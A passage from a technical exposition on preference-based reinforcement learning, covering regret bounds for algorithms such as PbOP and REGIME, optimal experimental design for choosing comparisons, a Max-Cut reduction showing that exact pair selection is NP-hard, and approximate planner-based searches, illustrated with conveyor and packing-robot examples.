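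**Keeping the survivors.** A policy π survives if, against every rival ρ, the average of

T̂(τ, τ') + preference bonus(τ, τ') + transition bonus(τ) + transition bonus(τ')

is at least ½. Here τ comes from π and τ' from ρ, both under the estimated transitions. In other words, π must have a chance of at least ½ against every rival once it gets the benefit of every doubt.

PbOP runs the pair of surviving policies with the largest average sum of the three bonuses. The argument for low regret is the same as before. Because π* survives, the bonuses of the chosen pair bound the regret in each round.

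### How often the learner can be surprised

The proof must still show that the sum of the bonuses is small. For linear rewards, the design matrix gave this bound, but a general function class has no such matrix. Chen and colleagues instead use the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which every comparison is new. A comparison is new if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier comparisons but differ noticeably on this one.

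Linear classes have a small eluder dimension. On the conveyor, the entries of every feature difference sum to zero, so the differences span only three dimensions. If each answer gave the exact reward difference, three well-chosen comparisons would determine all the others. Allowing for small disagreements α raises the eluder dimension to about d log(1/α) for d features.

At the other extreme, suppose exactly one of N objects is good and the class contains one function for each possibility. Learning that one object is bad reveals almost nothing about the others, so each new object can still be a surprise, and the eluder dimension is about N. If the objects are sequences of H actions, N is A^H.

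For an increasing link function such as the logistic one, Chen and colleagues use a bound of about dr² on the eluder dimension, where r is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. The logistic function's largest slope is ¼, so r = κ/4. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the horizon again, and r² is about 30 million when H = 10. The linear preference model, in which the probability itself is linear in known features, avoids this factor, and Chen and colleagues state their sharpest results for it.

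### The regret bound and its limit

Write d_T and d_P for the eluder dimensions of the preference and transition classes. The regret of PbOP is then at most of order

√(d_P · H · K · log N_P) + √(d_T · K · log N_T),

where N_P and N_T are the sizes of the two classes in the sense above. When both classes are linear, the logarithm of the size is itself roughly the number of features. If n_T features describe preferences and n_P describe transitions, the bound becomes n_P√(HK) + n_T√K, up to logarithmic factors. The number of states doesn't appear.

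Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. They start from a related problem in which the learner runs one policy per episode and receives a single label, good or bad. The learner can apply an algorithm for comparisons to this problem by running the two policies it proposes and collecting a label for each. If only one trajectory is good, the learner reports that one as preferred, and if the labels agree, it tosses a coin. When the trajectories have probabilities p and q of a good label, the first wins with probability (1 + p − q)/2, so p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 give 0.65. The simulated evaluator therefore follows a linear preference model, and any good algorithm for comparisons also works well for single labels.

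Chen and colleagues show that, with single labels, every algorithm has regret of at least order n_P√K + n_T√K in some environment, so the same holds for comparisons. Reducing the average regret per round to ε therefore takes at least order (n_P + n_T)²/ε² rounds in the worst case. PbOP's regret matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors and a factor of √H in the transition term. They conjecture that a finer analysis could remove the √H.

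An extension called PbOP+ runs n policies in each round and collects all n(n − 1)/2 comparisons between their trajectories. For the same total number of trajectories, the preference term in the regret falls by a factor of √n, while the transition term stays the same. PbOP+ collects n − 1 times as many comparisons per trajectory as it would with pairs, so it suits applications such as robotics, where trajectories are harder to obtain than answers. The search also becomes larger, since the conveyor's 64 policies form 2,016 pairs but 635,376 groups of four.

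### What the computer would have to do

A literal implementation would list every policy and remove those that fail the test. The table gives the number of deterministic policies for the conveyor and for the earlier toy problem with ten states, four actions and twenty steps.

| | Conveyor | Toy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that depend on step and state | 64 | about 10¹²⁰ |
| History-dependent policies | 16,384 | a number with about 7 × 10¹⁹ digits |
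| Numbers that describe Π_t | 21 | 1,641 |

In the toy problem, a history-dependent policy may need a separate action for each of about 10²⁰ possible sequences of states, so a computer could not store even one such policy as a table. There are also too many of these policies for the usual statistical argument, which relies on the logarithm of the number of candidates being small. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore consider only policies that are optimal for some θ in their proof, and show that the logarithm of the number needed to approximate all of these is polynomial. This keeps the data requirement low but does not provide a way to find the policies.

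The learner can maintain this large set of policies without storing it explicitly, although Wu and Sun object that it is unclear how to do so. With additive features and known transitions, the set Π_t depends only on θ̂, the design matrix and γ_t, which take d + d² + 1 numbers to store (last row of the table). For PbOP, the past data and the function classes similarly determine the set. This solves the memory problem, but the learner must still find the right pair of policies in a set that it can't list.

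The computational difficulty depends on the features. If they are additive and the transitions are known, every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current step and state, so there is no need to consider history-dependent policies. It is also easy to find one policy that has not been ruled out, because value iteration computes the optimal policy for θ̂, and no other policy has a higher value under that estimate.

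Testing whether a given policy π survives is also feasible, even though the test compares π with every rival. The left side of the inequality is a linear function of φ(ρ) plus a norm, so it is convex in φ(ρ). Occupancy measures satisfy linear conditions, so the feature expectations of all policies form a convex set. A single convex minimisation can therefore find the rival that makes the left side smallest, which takes polynomial time and replaces 10¹²⁰ separate checks.

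This fails when the learner chooses the pair, because it must maximise the norm instead of minimising it, and maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general. The remaining policies also do not form a convex set. Two extreme policies may both remain because little is known about them, while a policy that tosses a coin to choose between them is ruled out, because its average features are closer to those of a better policy and the margin for error is smaller.

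With PbOP's general function classes, the easier steps become hard too.

- Even the bonus of a single pair of trajectories requires a search for the two functions that fit the past data and disagree most. For linear functions there is a formula, if we ignore the bounds on the parameters. For a class such as neural networks, the search has no known efficient method.
- The transition bonus requires a further maximisation over V. Even for linear transition models, this means maximising a norm over a cube with one dimension per state, which is again a convex maximisation.
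- In the survival test, the most dangerous rival minimises an average over whole trajectories that need not split into steps, so value iteration does not apply. Estimating the average for one given pair of policies is not the difficulty, because the learner can simulate both under the estimated transitions.

According to Wu and Sun, the computation needed to search a version space defined by constraints on trajectories grows exponentially or faster with the length of the episode.

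Chen and colleagues call PbOP "computationally inefficient due to non-Markovian feedback", meaning feedback that depends on the whole trajectory, and suggest looking for efficient algorithms in a more restricted setting. Such feedback explains the need for history-dependent policies and the difficulty of the survival test. Additive features remove these two problems, but the search for the pair remains. Wu and Sun likewise note that the algorithms stay intractable with features of single state-action pairs. In the closing discussion of the 2023 conference version of their paper, Pacchiano and colleagues list tighter guarantees and larger state spaces as future work but do not mention running time.

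Efficient computation is sometimes possible with feedback on whole trajectories. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study the one-label problem in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* and give an algorithm with sublinear regret that they describe as statistically and computationally efficient. According to Wu and Sun, the computational efficiency depends on an additional assumption about how well the learner can explore the environment, and this assumption can fail even in tabular MDPs.

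In practice, researchers can replace the version space with a small sample from it. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version-space method for choosing comparisons from existing data. Its implementation instead trains several reward and value functions and picks the two recorded trajectories on which these functions disagree most.

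## Choosing the most informative pair of policies

Dueling RL tests which policies survive in order to keep regret low. If only the final policy matters, the learner can skip this test and, in every round, search all policies for the pair with the largest pair bonus and compare those two. This simpler rule needs close to the smallest possible number of comparisons, but it still has to find the best pair, the step that remained hard in Dueling RL even with additive rewards and known transitions. Finding that pair exactly is NP-hard. A cruder search runs in polynomial time but needs more comparisons.

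### Optimal design

The rule comes from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about choosing measurements before making them. The usual motive, according to lecture notes from the University of Washington, is to fit the model with as few trials as possible when each trial is expensive. Here each trial compares two policies, π and π', and the learner controls their feature difference x = φ(π) − φ(π') by choosing which policies to run.

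A design ρ assigns each possible x a share of the comparisons. A D-optimal design (D for determinant) maximises

log det M(ρ), where M(ρ) = Σ ρ(x) x xᵀ.

After N comparisons in these proportions, the design matrix V is λI + N·M(ρ). The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to its radius to the power d, divided by √det V, so a larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid.

A D-optimal design limits the uncertainty about every pair of policies, even though an ellipsoid of small volume can in general be long in one direction. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that under such a design, the largest value of xᵀM(ρ)⁻¹x over all x is exactly d. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use this theorem as background for their own method. No design can make this maximum smaller, because the average of xᵀM(ρ)⁻¹x under ρ is the trace of M(ρ)⁻¹M(ρ), which is d for every design, and the maximum is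 at least the average. If we ignore rounding, N comparisons chosen by a D-optimal design therefore bring every squared pair bonus down to at most d/N.

For example, suppose a robot packs a parcel in H steps and can do each step in one of two ways, + or −. Its choices do not affect later steps, so each step has only one state. Let e_h be the vector with a 1 in entry h and zeros elsewhere. Choosing + at step h has the feature vector e_h and choosing − has −e_h, so d = H, and θ_h measures how much the evaluator likes + at that step. A deterministic policy is a list of H signs, and φ(π) is that list.

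With four steps, the obvious plan is to test one step at a time, using pairs of policies that differ only at that step. Another plan is to compare each of the policies (+,+,+,+), (+,+,−,−), (+,−,+,−) and (+,−,−,+) with its opposite. The four lists of signs are orthogonal, so the answers still let us separate the effects of the four steps. The table assumes 100 comparisons, divided equally, and λ = 16.

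| Design | V | Largest squared bonus |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 116 I | 16/116 ≈ 0.14 |
| Four orthogonal patterns | 416 I | 16/416 ≈ 0.04 |

The second design is D-optimal and agrees with d/N = 0.04. It does better because every comparison tests all four steps at once. For large N, the first design needs four times as many comparisons to reach the same certainty, or H times as many when there are H steps.

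But the bonus does not account for how predictable an answer is. If θ = (1, 1, 1, 1), the policies (+,+,+,+) and (−,−,−,−) differ in reward by 8, so comparing them reveals far less about the size of θ than comparing two policies that differ at only one step, whose rewards differ by 2. Yet the first comparison adds four times as much to the trace of V. The theory covers such cases only through the worst-case constant κ.

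### Why the largest bonus is a good choice

A learner cannot compute the D-optimal design over all pairs of policies by listing them, because there are too many. It can build a design greedily, one pair at a time. A standard identity for determinants shows what each new pair contributes:

det(V + x xᵀ) = det(V) · (1 + ‖x‖²), with the norm of V⁻¹.

The pair with the largest bonus is therefore the pair that increases the determinant most.

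The elliptical potential argument, which also lies behind the bound on the bonuses in Dueling RL, turns this identity into a guarantee. Let b_n be the bonus of the n-th pair, L the greatest possible length of a feature difference, and λ at least L². Taking logarithms and summing over N rounds gives

Σ log(1 + b_n²) = log det V_{N+1} − log det V_1 ≤ d log(1 + N/d).

The inequality holds because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of V. Each comparison adds at most L² to the eigenvalues' sum, and for a given sum the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal. The choice of λ keeps every b_n² at or below 1, so b_n² ≤ 2 log(1 + b_n²). The squared bonuses therefore sum to at most 2d log(1 + N/d).

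This much is true of any sequence of pairs, including the same pair 100 times. The greedy choice matters in the last step. V only grows, so the bonus of any given pair can only fall over time. The largest bonus that remains after N rounds belongs to some pair that was available in every earlier round, and each time the learner chose a pair with a bonus at least as large. The largest remaining squared bonus therefore cannot exceed the average of the b_n², which gives

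largest squared bonus ≤ 2d log(1 + N/d) / N.

This matches the optimal d/N up to a factor of 2 log(1 + N/d). The greedy rule often does better than its bound. For the packing robot with four steps, λ = 16 and N = 100, the bound is 0.26. The first pair can be any two opposite policies, since these all tie, and each of the next three pairs is orthogonal to the earlier ones. The rule then repeats this cycle, which gives the D-optimal design in the table.

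### Exploring before anyone knows the reward

None of these calculations use the evaluator's answers, because V depends only on which policies the learner compared. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to separate exploration from human feedback. Its algorithm, REGIME, has five stages.

1. Explore the environment without any rewards and estimate the transition probabilities. The estimate must be accurate on average along the trajectories of every policy, which requires a separate exploration subroutine. Such subroutines exist for tabular MDPs and for low-rank MDPs, where the transition probabilities factor through a small number of features that the learner may not know.
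2. Start from V = λI. Find the pair of policies with the largest bonus under the estimated transitions, add x xᵀ to V, and repeat until there are N pairs. This stage takes place entirely inside the estimated model.
3. Run both policies of each pair once in the real environment, and ask people which trajectory of each pair they prefer.
4. Estimate θ̂ by maximum likelihood.
5. Return the policy π̂ that is best for θ̂ under the estimated transitions.

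Dueling RL and PbOP need an answer in every round before they can choose the next pair, so evaluators have to wait for the robot. With REGIME, any number of people can label the pairs in parallel. Zhan and colleagues compare this to how OpenAI collected data for InstructGPT. The same trajectories can also be reused for a different evaluator or task, as long as the new reward is linear in the same features.

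The proof combines the pair bonus with the confidence ellipsoid. Suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the transitions. Since π̂ is the best policy for θ̂, it loses to the truly best policy π* by at most

⟨θ* − θ̂, φ(π*) − φ(π̂)⟩ ≤ ‖θ* − θ̂‖ · ‖φ(π*) − φ(π̂)‖,

with the first norm taken in V and the second in V⁻¹. The second factor is the pair bonus of π* and π̂. The learner does not know π*, but after N greedy rounds every pair has a bonus of order √(d/N) or less, including this one. The radius of the ellipsoid is of order κ√d in their analysis. The shortfall is then about κd/√N, and it falls below ε once N is of order κ²d²/ε².

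The full theorem allows a separate reward vector for each step, with d features per step. At the smallest permitted λ, the number of comparisons also contains a factor H⁵, which is 3.2 million for H = 20. With the sharper radius of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the same argument would give κd²/ε².

The number of comparisons does not depend on the number of states or actions, or on the size of the policy class. Zhan and colleagues compare their algorithm with Dueling RL for tabular transitions and linear rewards, omitting factors of H and the bounds on features and parameters.

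| | Pairs of trajectories | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling RL | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² |
| REGIME | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

REGIME learns the transitions without human answers, so the first term disappears from the last column. How much this reduces the number of comparisons depends on the features. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 features and κ = 5.09, the number falls from about 40 million/ε² to 2,600/ε². In the toy problem, with 10 states, 4 actions, one feature per state-action pair and the same κ, it falls only from about 57,000/ε² to 41,000/ε².

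A second version of the algorithm covers linear MDPs, where estimating every transition probability would make the number of trajectories depend on the number of states, S. The learner needs the transitions only to compute φ(π), and each entry of φ(π) is the value of π for an artificial reward equal to that one feature. The learner can therefore estimate each entry by ordinary policy evaluation from exploratory data, and the number of trajectories does not depend on S either. Zhan and colleagues describe this as a first for preference-based learning in linear MDPs.

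A third version reduces κ by changing what evaluators compare. They see two actions in the same state and judge each by the total reward that would follow under optimal behaviour. κ then depends on the largest loss from a single wrong action, which is often much smaller than the range of total rewards. On the conveyor, one wrong action loses at most 1 (working fast on a jammed line at step 2), while trajectories can differ by up to 3, so κ falls from 22.1 to 5.09. But evaluators must know how best to continue from each action, which they may find harder than judging two finished trajectories. This version also chooses its policies by maximising a norm.

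All three versions guarantee a good final policy but not low regret. The learner selects pairs only for the information they provide, so it may run poor policies many times before receiving feedback that they are poor.

### Gradient ascent as a substitute

The second stage of REGIME requires a maximisation over all pairs of policies, N times. Zhan and colleagues write that most of the computing cost lies here, and they suggest gradient ascent. Suppose that a vector of parameters ν, such as the weights of a neural network, determines the policy π. The gradient of the squared bonus with respect to ν is

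2 · (∂φ(π)/∂ν) · V⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π')).

Every step of this procedure is practical. The learner can estimate φ(π) and φ(π') by simulating both policies in the learned model. Each entry of φ(π) is a value, so standard policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE can estimate its derivative.

But the theorem assumes that the learner finds the best pair, and gradient ascent can stop at a pair that is better only than its close neighbours. Fitting θ̂ avoids this problem because it minimises a convex loss. The pair bonus is also convex, but the learner has to maximise it. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore describe REGIME as relying on an intractable maximisation oracle.

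### Why the exact search is hard

φ(π) is a linear function of the occupancy measure, and a norm of a linear function is convex. With known transitions, the search for the best pair is therefore the maximisation of a convex function over a polytope, the set of all pairs of occupancy measures.

A convex function on a polytope has a maximum at one of the corners. *Nonlinear Integer Programming* (2009) gives this property as the starting point for practical methods. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, so the learner can ignore randomised ones, but that still leaves up to A^(SH) policies. A linear function also has a maximum at a corner, and a solver can find it by moving repeatedly to a neighbouring corner with a higher value until there is none. With a convex function, the same method can stop at a corner whose value is higher than its neighbours' but lower than that of some distant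 corner.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor met this difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020), which studies a related problem where the learner sees each episode's total reward as a number. Their first algorithm is optimistic, and in each episode it chooses the policy that maximises the estimated value plus a multiple of a norm of the occupancy measure. They point out that this is a convex maximisation, which is NP-hard in general, and that dynamic programming does not apply because the norm is not linear in the occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply the argument to comparisons. The squared bonus is a positive definite quadratic form, and *On the complexity of nonlinear mixed-integer optimization* (2010) lists maximising such forms as NP-hard when the number of variables can grow.

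Convex maximisation is NP-hard in general, but some convex maximisation problems are easy. For example, if the set of feature expectations were a ball, the best pair would lie along the eigenvector of V with the smallest eigenvalue, which can be computed quickly. The general result therefore does not prove that searching over pairs of policies in an MDP is hard. The reduction below, from a known NP-hard problem, is meant to prove this. It is a derivation for the preference setting, not a published theorem.

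The known problem is Max-Cut, which is to divide a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. A graph with H nodes corresponds to the packing robot with H steps, one for each node. Every deterministic policy x divides the nodes into those with + and those with −.

The feature difference of two policies can be any vector with entries between −2 and 2. The bonus is convex, so it is largest at a corner of this cube, where every entry is 2 or −2. The best pair is therefore a deterministic policy x and its opposite −x, with squared bonus 4xᵀV⁻¹x.

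**The past comparisons.** For each edge between nodes i and j, suppose that the learner has compared two trajectories that differ only in steps i and j, with + at both steps in the first and − at both in the second. The feature difference is 2e_i + 2e_j, which adds 4 to the entries (i, i), (j, j), (i, j) and (j, i) of V. Further comparisons of trajectories that differ in a single step add 4 to one diagonal entry at a time, until all diagonal entries have the same value c. The result is

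V = cI + 4G,

where G is the adjacency matrix of the graph, with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and zeros elsewhere.

**The bonus counts cut edges.** For large c, we can expand the inverse as a series:

V⁻¹ = (1/c) · (I − (4/c)G + (16/c²)G² − …).

Let m be the number of edges and cut(x) the number that x cuts. An edge contributes 2 to xᵀGx if its ends have the same sign and −2 if they have different signs, so xᵀGx = 2m − 4·cut(x). The squared bonus is then

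4xᵀV⁻¹x = (4/c) · [H − 8m/c + (16/c)·cut(x) + remainder].

Each cut edge raises the bracket by 16/c. If c is at least 8H, the remainder, which contains the terms from G² onwards, differs between two policies by at most 64H³/c². With c = 8H³ this bound is 8/c, half the increase from a single edge, so the pair with the largest bonus always gives a maximum cut.

Reaching this value of c with λ = 4 takes about 2H⁴ comparisons, so the construction has polynomial size. A polynomial-time method for finding the best pair would therefore solve Max-Cut in polynomial time. The environment has known, deterministic transitions, one state per step and two actions, so neither random transitions nor a large state space causes the difficulty. The argument also works for tabular rewards, which have a separate coordinate for each state-action pair, because the two coordinates of a step always change together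 in opposite directions.

### A graph with three nodes

The smallest interesting graph is the triangle, in which each of three nodes connects to the other two. Any division of the nodes into two non-empty groups cuts exactly two of the three edges.

With λ = 4, one comparison for each edge raises the diagonal entries of V to 12, since each node has two edges. Two single-step comparisons for each of the three steps raise them to 20. After these nine comparisons, V has 20 on the diagonal and 4 everywhere else. Its eigenvalue is 28 in the direction (1, 1, 1) and 16 in all perpendicular directions.

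| Policy (compared with its opposite) | Edges cut | Squared bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (+,+,+) | 0 | 12/28 ≈ 0.43 |
| (+,+,−) | 2 | 20/28 ≈ 0.71 |

The policies (+,−,+) and (−,+,+) also give 0.71, by symmetry. This ranking makes sense because the edge comparisons always changed two steps in the same direction, which gave the learner a good deal of information about sums such as θ₁ + θ₂ and less about differences such as θ₁ − θ₃. Comparing (+,+,−) with its opposite provides more information about the differences.

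No score assigned to individual steps can reproduce this ranking, because whether + or − is more informative at step 3 depends on the policy's actions at steps 1 and 2, even though the robot is in the same state either way.

The triangle also shows how gradient ascent can fail. Suppose it has reached the pair (+,+,+) and (−,−,−), with squared bonus 0.43. To reach a better pair, it must reverse both policies at one step, and it can do this only gradually, by making the policies choose at random at that step. As the probabilities change, the squared bonus falls to 0.33 before rising to 0.71, so a method that moves only by small improvements will stay at 0.43. A few restarts would solve the problem here, but no fixed number of restarts is known to be enough for large graphs.

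### How much the reduction proves

The reduction applies to finding the exact maximum. With c = 8H³, V is nearly a multiple of the identity, so all pairs of opposite policies have almost the same bonus. The best cut may exceed the next best by a relative amount of only about 1/H⁴. A learner would lose almost nothing by comparing any of these pairs, so the reduction does not rule out good approximations. For the packing robot, a standard method based on semidefinite programming (a generalisation of linear programming to matrices) finds a pair with at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the largest squared bonus. That method relies on the cube shape of the problem, so it does not directly apply to the occupancy measures of other MDPs.

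The construction also assumes a particular history of comparisons. REGIME selects its own comparisons, starting from V = λI, and might never produce the matrices that encode difficult graphs. The reduction rules out only a polynomial-time subroutine that finds the best pair for every V that comparisons can produce. A general implementation of the second stage would need such a subroutine.

Learning what the evaluator of the packing robot wants is not hard either. The learner can test one step at a time, as in the first design above, which requires no search. This design needs about H times as many comparisons as the optimal one, but the number is still polynomial in H (for a given κ). Whether some learning problems are hard for every algorithm is a separate question.

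### Searching with a planner

A planner that handles additive rewards is enough for an approximate search. The pair bonus is a norm, and we can write any norm of this kind as a maximum of linear functions:

‖x‖ = max ⟨V^(−1/2)u, x⟩, over all vectors u of length 1.

For a fixed u, the vector θ_u = V^(−1/2)u defines an ordinary additive reward. One planning call finds the policy with the highest value under θ_u, and a second call with −θ_u finds the policy with the lowest. These two policies are the pair that differs most in the direction u. The largest pair bonus is the largest such difference over all u, so the only remaining difficulty is to find the u that attains it.

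If there are few features, the learner can try a grid of directions. With d = 2, the directions lie on a circle, and u and −u give the same pair. Eighteen directions at intervals of 10° cover the half circle, so the best direction is at most 5° from one of them. Since cos 5° ≈ 0.996, 36 planning calls find a pair with at least 99.6% of the largest bonus. In d dimensions, at most 5^d directions are enough to guarantee 87.5% of the largest bonus. For fixed d, the running time is polynomial in S, A and H, in line with the positive results for fixed dimension that *Nonlinear Integer Programming* covers. The bound is 125 directions for three features and about 10²⁸ for the toy problem, which has 40 features in tabular form.

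A much smaller set of directions, the d coordinate vectors, gives a weaker guarantee. The reward vectors θ_u are then the columns of V^(−1/2). The algorithm runs the planner twice for each column and keeps the pair with the largest bonus. Let x* be the feature difference of the truly best pair, and let w = V^(−1/2)x*. The largest bonus is ‖w‖, so at least one of the d entries of w has absolute value at least ‖w‖/√d. The planning calls for that column find a pair that differs by at least this much in the same direction, and a pair's bonus is never smaller than its difference in one direction. So 2d planning calls always find a pair whose bonus is within a factor √d of the largest.

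For the toy problem this takes 80 planning calls per round. Each call takes 8,000 multiplications, for a total of 640,000, and computing V^(−1/2) adds a small multiple of 40³ = 64,000. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second.

Approximate search requires more comparisons. If every chosen pair has at least 1/α of the largest bonus, the elliptical potential argument still works, but its bound on the largest remaining bonus grows by a factor of α. Because the bonus falls as 1/√N, the learner needs α² times as many comparisons to compensate. The 87.5% grid therefore needs about 31% more comparisons, and the search along columns needs d times as many. REGIME with the column search would need on the order of κ²d³/ε² comparisons instead of κ²d²/ε², which is 40 times as many for the toy problem.

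This loss can occur with the packing robot. When V = λI, each column of V^(−1/2) rewards a single step. All choices at the other steps are tied, so if the planner breaks ties the same way in both calls, the two policies differ at only one step. The search then tests one step at a time, which takes H times as many comparisons as the optimal design.

In other cases, the result is better than the guarantee. In the triangle, the first column of V^(−1/2) is about (0.23, −0.02, −0.02). With this column as the reward, the best policy is (+,−,−) and the worst is (−,+,+), so the first two planning calls find a pair with the maximum squared bonus of 0.71.

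The idea of searching along columns goes back to *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback* (Dani, Hayes and Kakade, 2008), which studies linear bandits. In this setting, a learner repeatedly picks a vector from a given set and observes a noisy reward that is linear in the vector. One of the paper's algorithms, ConfidenceBall₂, acts optimistically over a confidence ellipsoid. According to *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback* (2015), its regret is of order d√T, but each round requires a convex maximisation. Dani and colleagues therefore also gave a version that encloses the ellipsoid in a polytope with only 2d corners, which lie along the columns of V^(−1/2) on either side of the current estimate. A linear function over the polytope is largest at a corner, so each round needs only 2d linear optimisations. The regret rises by a factor of √d, which again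 means d times as many rounds for the same average regret. The version for pairs of policies described above, including its count of comparisons, is derived from their idea and is not stated in the literature on preferences.

Richer feedback can make the design problem easier. *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits* (2020) gives an algorithm that needs only a linear maximisation oracle when the learner sees a separate reward for each component of its choice, which corresponds to seeing the reward of every step. A comparison of whole trajectories provides only a single bit about all the steps. Even with this one-bit feedback, the learner can replace the 2d fixed columns with random directions, and several later algorithms do so using only one or two planning calls per round.

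## What dynamic programming can and cannot plan for

Value iteration is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards and stores one answer for each state. It finds the best policy for an additive reward in a fraction of a second, but it cannot find the pair of policies with the largest bonus. We can try to make other objectives fit this method by adding information about the past to the state, but the table of answers then grows exponentially with the number of features. We can also try replacing the bonus with a larger one that is a sum over steps, but this larger bonus may never shrink.

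### Two conditions

Backward recursion needs an additive objective, which is the expected sum of per-step terms that each depend only on the step, the current state and the current action. It also needs a sufficient state, meaning that once we know the current state and action, knowing the earlier history doesn't help predict the next state.

When both conditions hold, the planner can store one number per state and step instead of one for every possible history, as it did for the conveyor. We can always satisfy one condition by making the other harder to satisfy. For example, any reward for a whole trajectory becomes additive if the robot receives all of it at the last step and nothing before. But then the state must contain everything about the past that affects that reward, and planning gets harder the more the state has to contain.

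Planning for an additive reward in an MDP requires no memory beyond the state, but planning for the pair bonus requires a lot. We can see this in the packing robot with three steps and the nine comparisons from the triangle example. The table gives the squared bonus for each policy compared with its opposite.

| Actions at steps 1 and 2 | + at step 3 | − at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.43 | 0.71 |
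| +, − | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −, + | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −, − | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The best last action is − after (+,+) and + after (−,−), although the state is the same. No sum of three per-step terms can produce this, because changing the last action from + to − would then change the squared bonus by the same amount after any earlier actions. Here the squared bonus rises by 0.29 after (+,+) and falls by 0.29 after (−,−).

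It is not enough to remember the bonus so far either, because (+,+) and (−,−) have the same bonus after two steps. If x is the sum of the features so far and y is the feature vector of the next step, then

‖x + y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² + 2xᵀV⁻¹y.

The last term depends on the direction of x as well as its length. It remains when we fix one policy of the pair and optimise only the other, as in the optimistic methods that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe, which typically fix the policy from the previous round.

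### Rewards for whole trajectories

Some trajectory-level rewards need much less memory. One example is the penalty for ever jamming the conveyor, which made the best policy depend on the history. Suppose the penalty is 1 and an episode lasts five steps. The table gives the most reward the robot can collect from step 3 onwards, after subtracting any new penalty.

| Line at step 3 | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
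| clear, jammed earlier | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| clear, never jammed | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Adding one bit to the state to record whether a jam has occurred is enough to tell the two cases apart. The robot then receives the penalty at the first jam, and the objective is additive again.

Dynamic programming can plan for another common objective with a single extra number. Suppose the reward is additive but the robot wants to maximise its probability of beating a fixed opponent trajectory, and this probability is the logistic function of its lead. Near the end, the robot can either add 1 to its lead for certain or take a gamble with the same average gain, which adds 3 or subtracts 1 with equal probability.

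- If it is behind by 3, the safe choice wins with probability 0.12 and the gamble with probability 0.26.
- If it is ahead by 2, the safe choice wins with probability 0.95 and the gamble with probability 0.86.

The best action depends on the current lead, so the planner must add the lead to the state.

An arbitrary trajectory-level reward may have no short summary. Wu and Sun note that one of their algorithms would work unchanged for such rewards, except that it is unclear how to plan efficiently, even in a tabular MDP. The next section discusses whether any algorithm could do so.

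### Adding the feature sum to the state

If an objective depends on the trajectory only through its features φ(τ), dynamic programming can always plan for it by keeping track of the running feature sum. The planner replaces each state s with a pair (s, x), where x is the sum of the feature vectors so far. It gives the whole objective as a reward at the end of the trajectory and runs ordinary value iteration.

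If every feature is −1, 0 or 1 at each step, each entry of x is a whole number between −H and H. There are then at most (2H+1)^d possible values of x, and the running time grows by the same factor. The toy problem with ten states, four actions and twenty steps took 8,000 multiplications without tracking x.

| Features d | Possible sums, 41^d | Multiplications, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 328,000 |
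| 2 | 1,681 | 13 million |
| 3 | 68,921 | 551 million |
| 5 | 116 million | 930 billion |
| 40 | about 3 × 10⁶⁴ | about 3 × 10⁶⁸ |

The method is polynomial in H when the number of features is fixed, and it is practical for two or three features. The last row is the tabular case, with one feature per state-action pair. The bound is loose there because the features only count visits, and the counts must add up to the number of steps taken. Even so, about 10¹⁵ combinations of counts are possible after nineteen steps.

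For the packing robot, the feature sum records every action the robot takes, so the planner lists all 2^H policies. We should expect some failure of this kind, because finding the best pair exactly is NP-hard, by the reduction from Max-Cut.

Random transitions add a further complication, because the running sum describes one trajectory while the pair bonus uses averages over trajectories. If a policy reaches features x or −x with equal probability, its average features are zero even if x is large. With a fixed reference vector x₀, value iteration on the larger state therefore maximises the average of ‖φ(τ) − x₀‖ instead of ‖φ(π) − x₀‖.

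The average norm can safely replace the norm of the average. It is never smaller, so it still covers the uncertainty, and it shrinks fast enough. Efroni and colleagues make the same replacement to bound the sum of the bonuses in their trajectory-feedback problem, and then bound the sum of the average norms. This works because their design matrix is built from the trajectories that actually occurred.

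For the pair bonus, however, the previous section's approximate search usually needs less computation. With three features, it searches 125 directions using 250 planning calls, or two million multiplications in the toy problem. The larger state is more useful for trajectory-level rewards, which may not be a maximum of a few additive rewards.

### One bonus per step

The alternative is to change the bonus. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so

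‖φ(π) − φ(π')‖ ≤ E_π Σ ‖φ(s_h, a_h)‖ + E_π' Σ ‖φ(s_h, a_h)‖,

where all norms use V⁻¹, the sums run over the steps, and the expectations are over trajectories of the two policies. The right side is a valid bonus because it is at least as large as the true uncertainty. It is also additive, with ‖φ(s, a)‖ as the reward for taking action a in state s, so value iteration can maximise it without a larger state.

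But the sum of per-step bonuses may be a poor guide to exploration. Each policy's sum has the same form, so the same policy maximises both. If the transitions are deterministic and the planner breaks ties consistently, the learner compares a trajectory with itself and learns nothing. Fixing one of the policies avoids this, but the total can still fail to distinguish between pairs whose true bonuses differ. In the triangle example, + and − have the same per-step bonus of 0.23, so every pair of deterministic policies gets a total of 1.39.

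The summed bonus may also stay large however many comparisons the learner makes. Suppose a robot can either send a parcel straight out or inspect it, which always means scanning it at the first step and weighing it at the second. Scanning has the feature vector (1, 0), weighing has (0, 1), and sending the parcel straight out has zeros at both steps. Each comparison is between an inspected parcel and an uninspected one, so the feature difference is always (1, 1).

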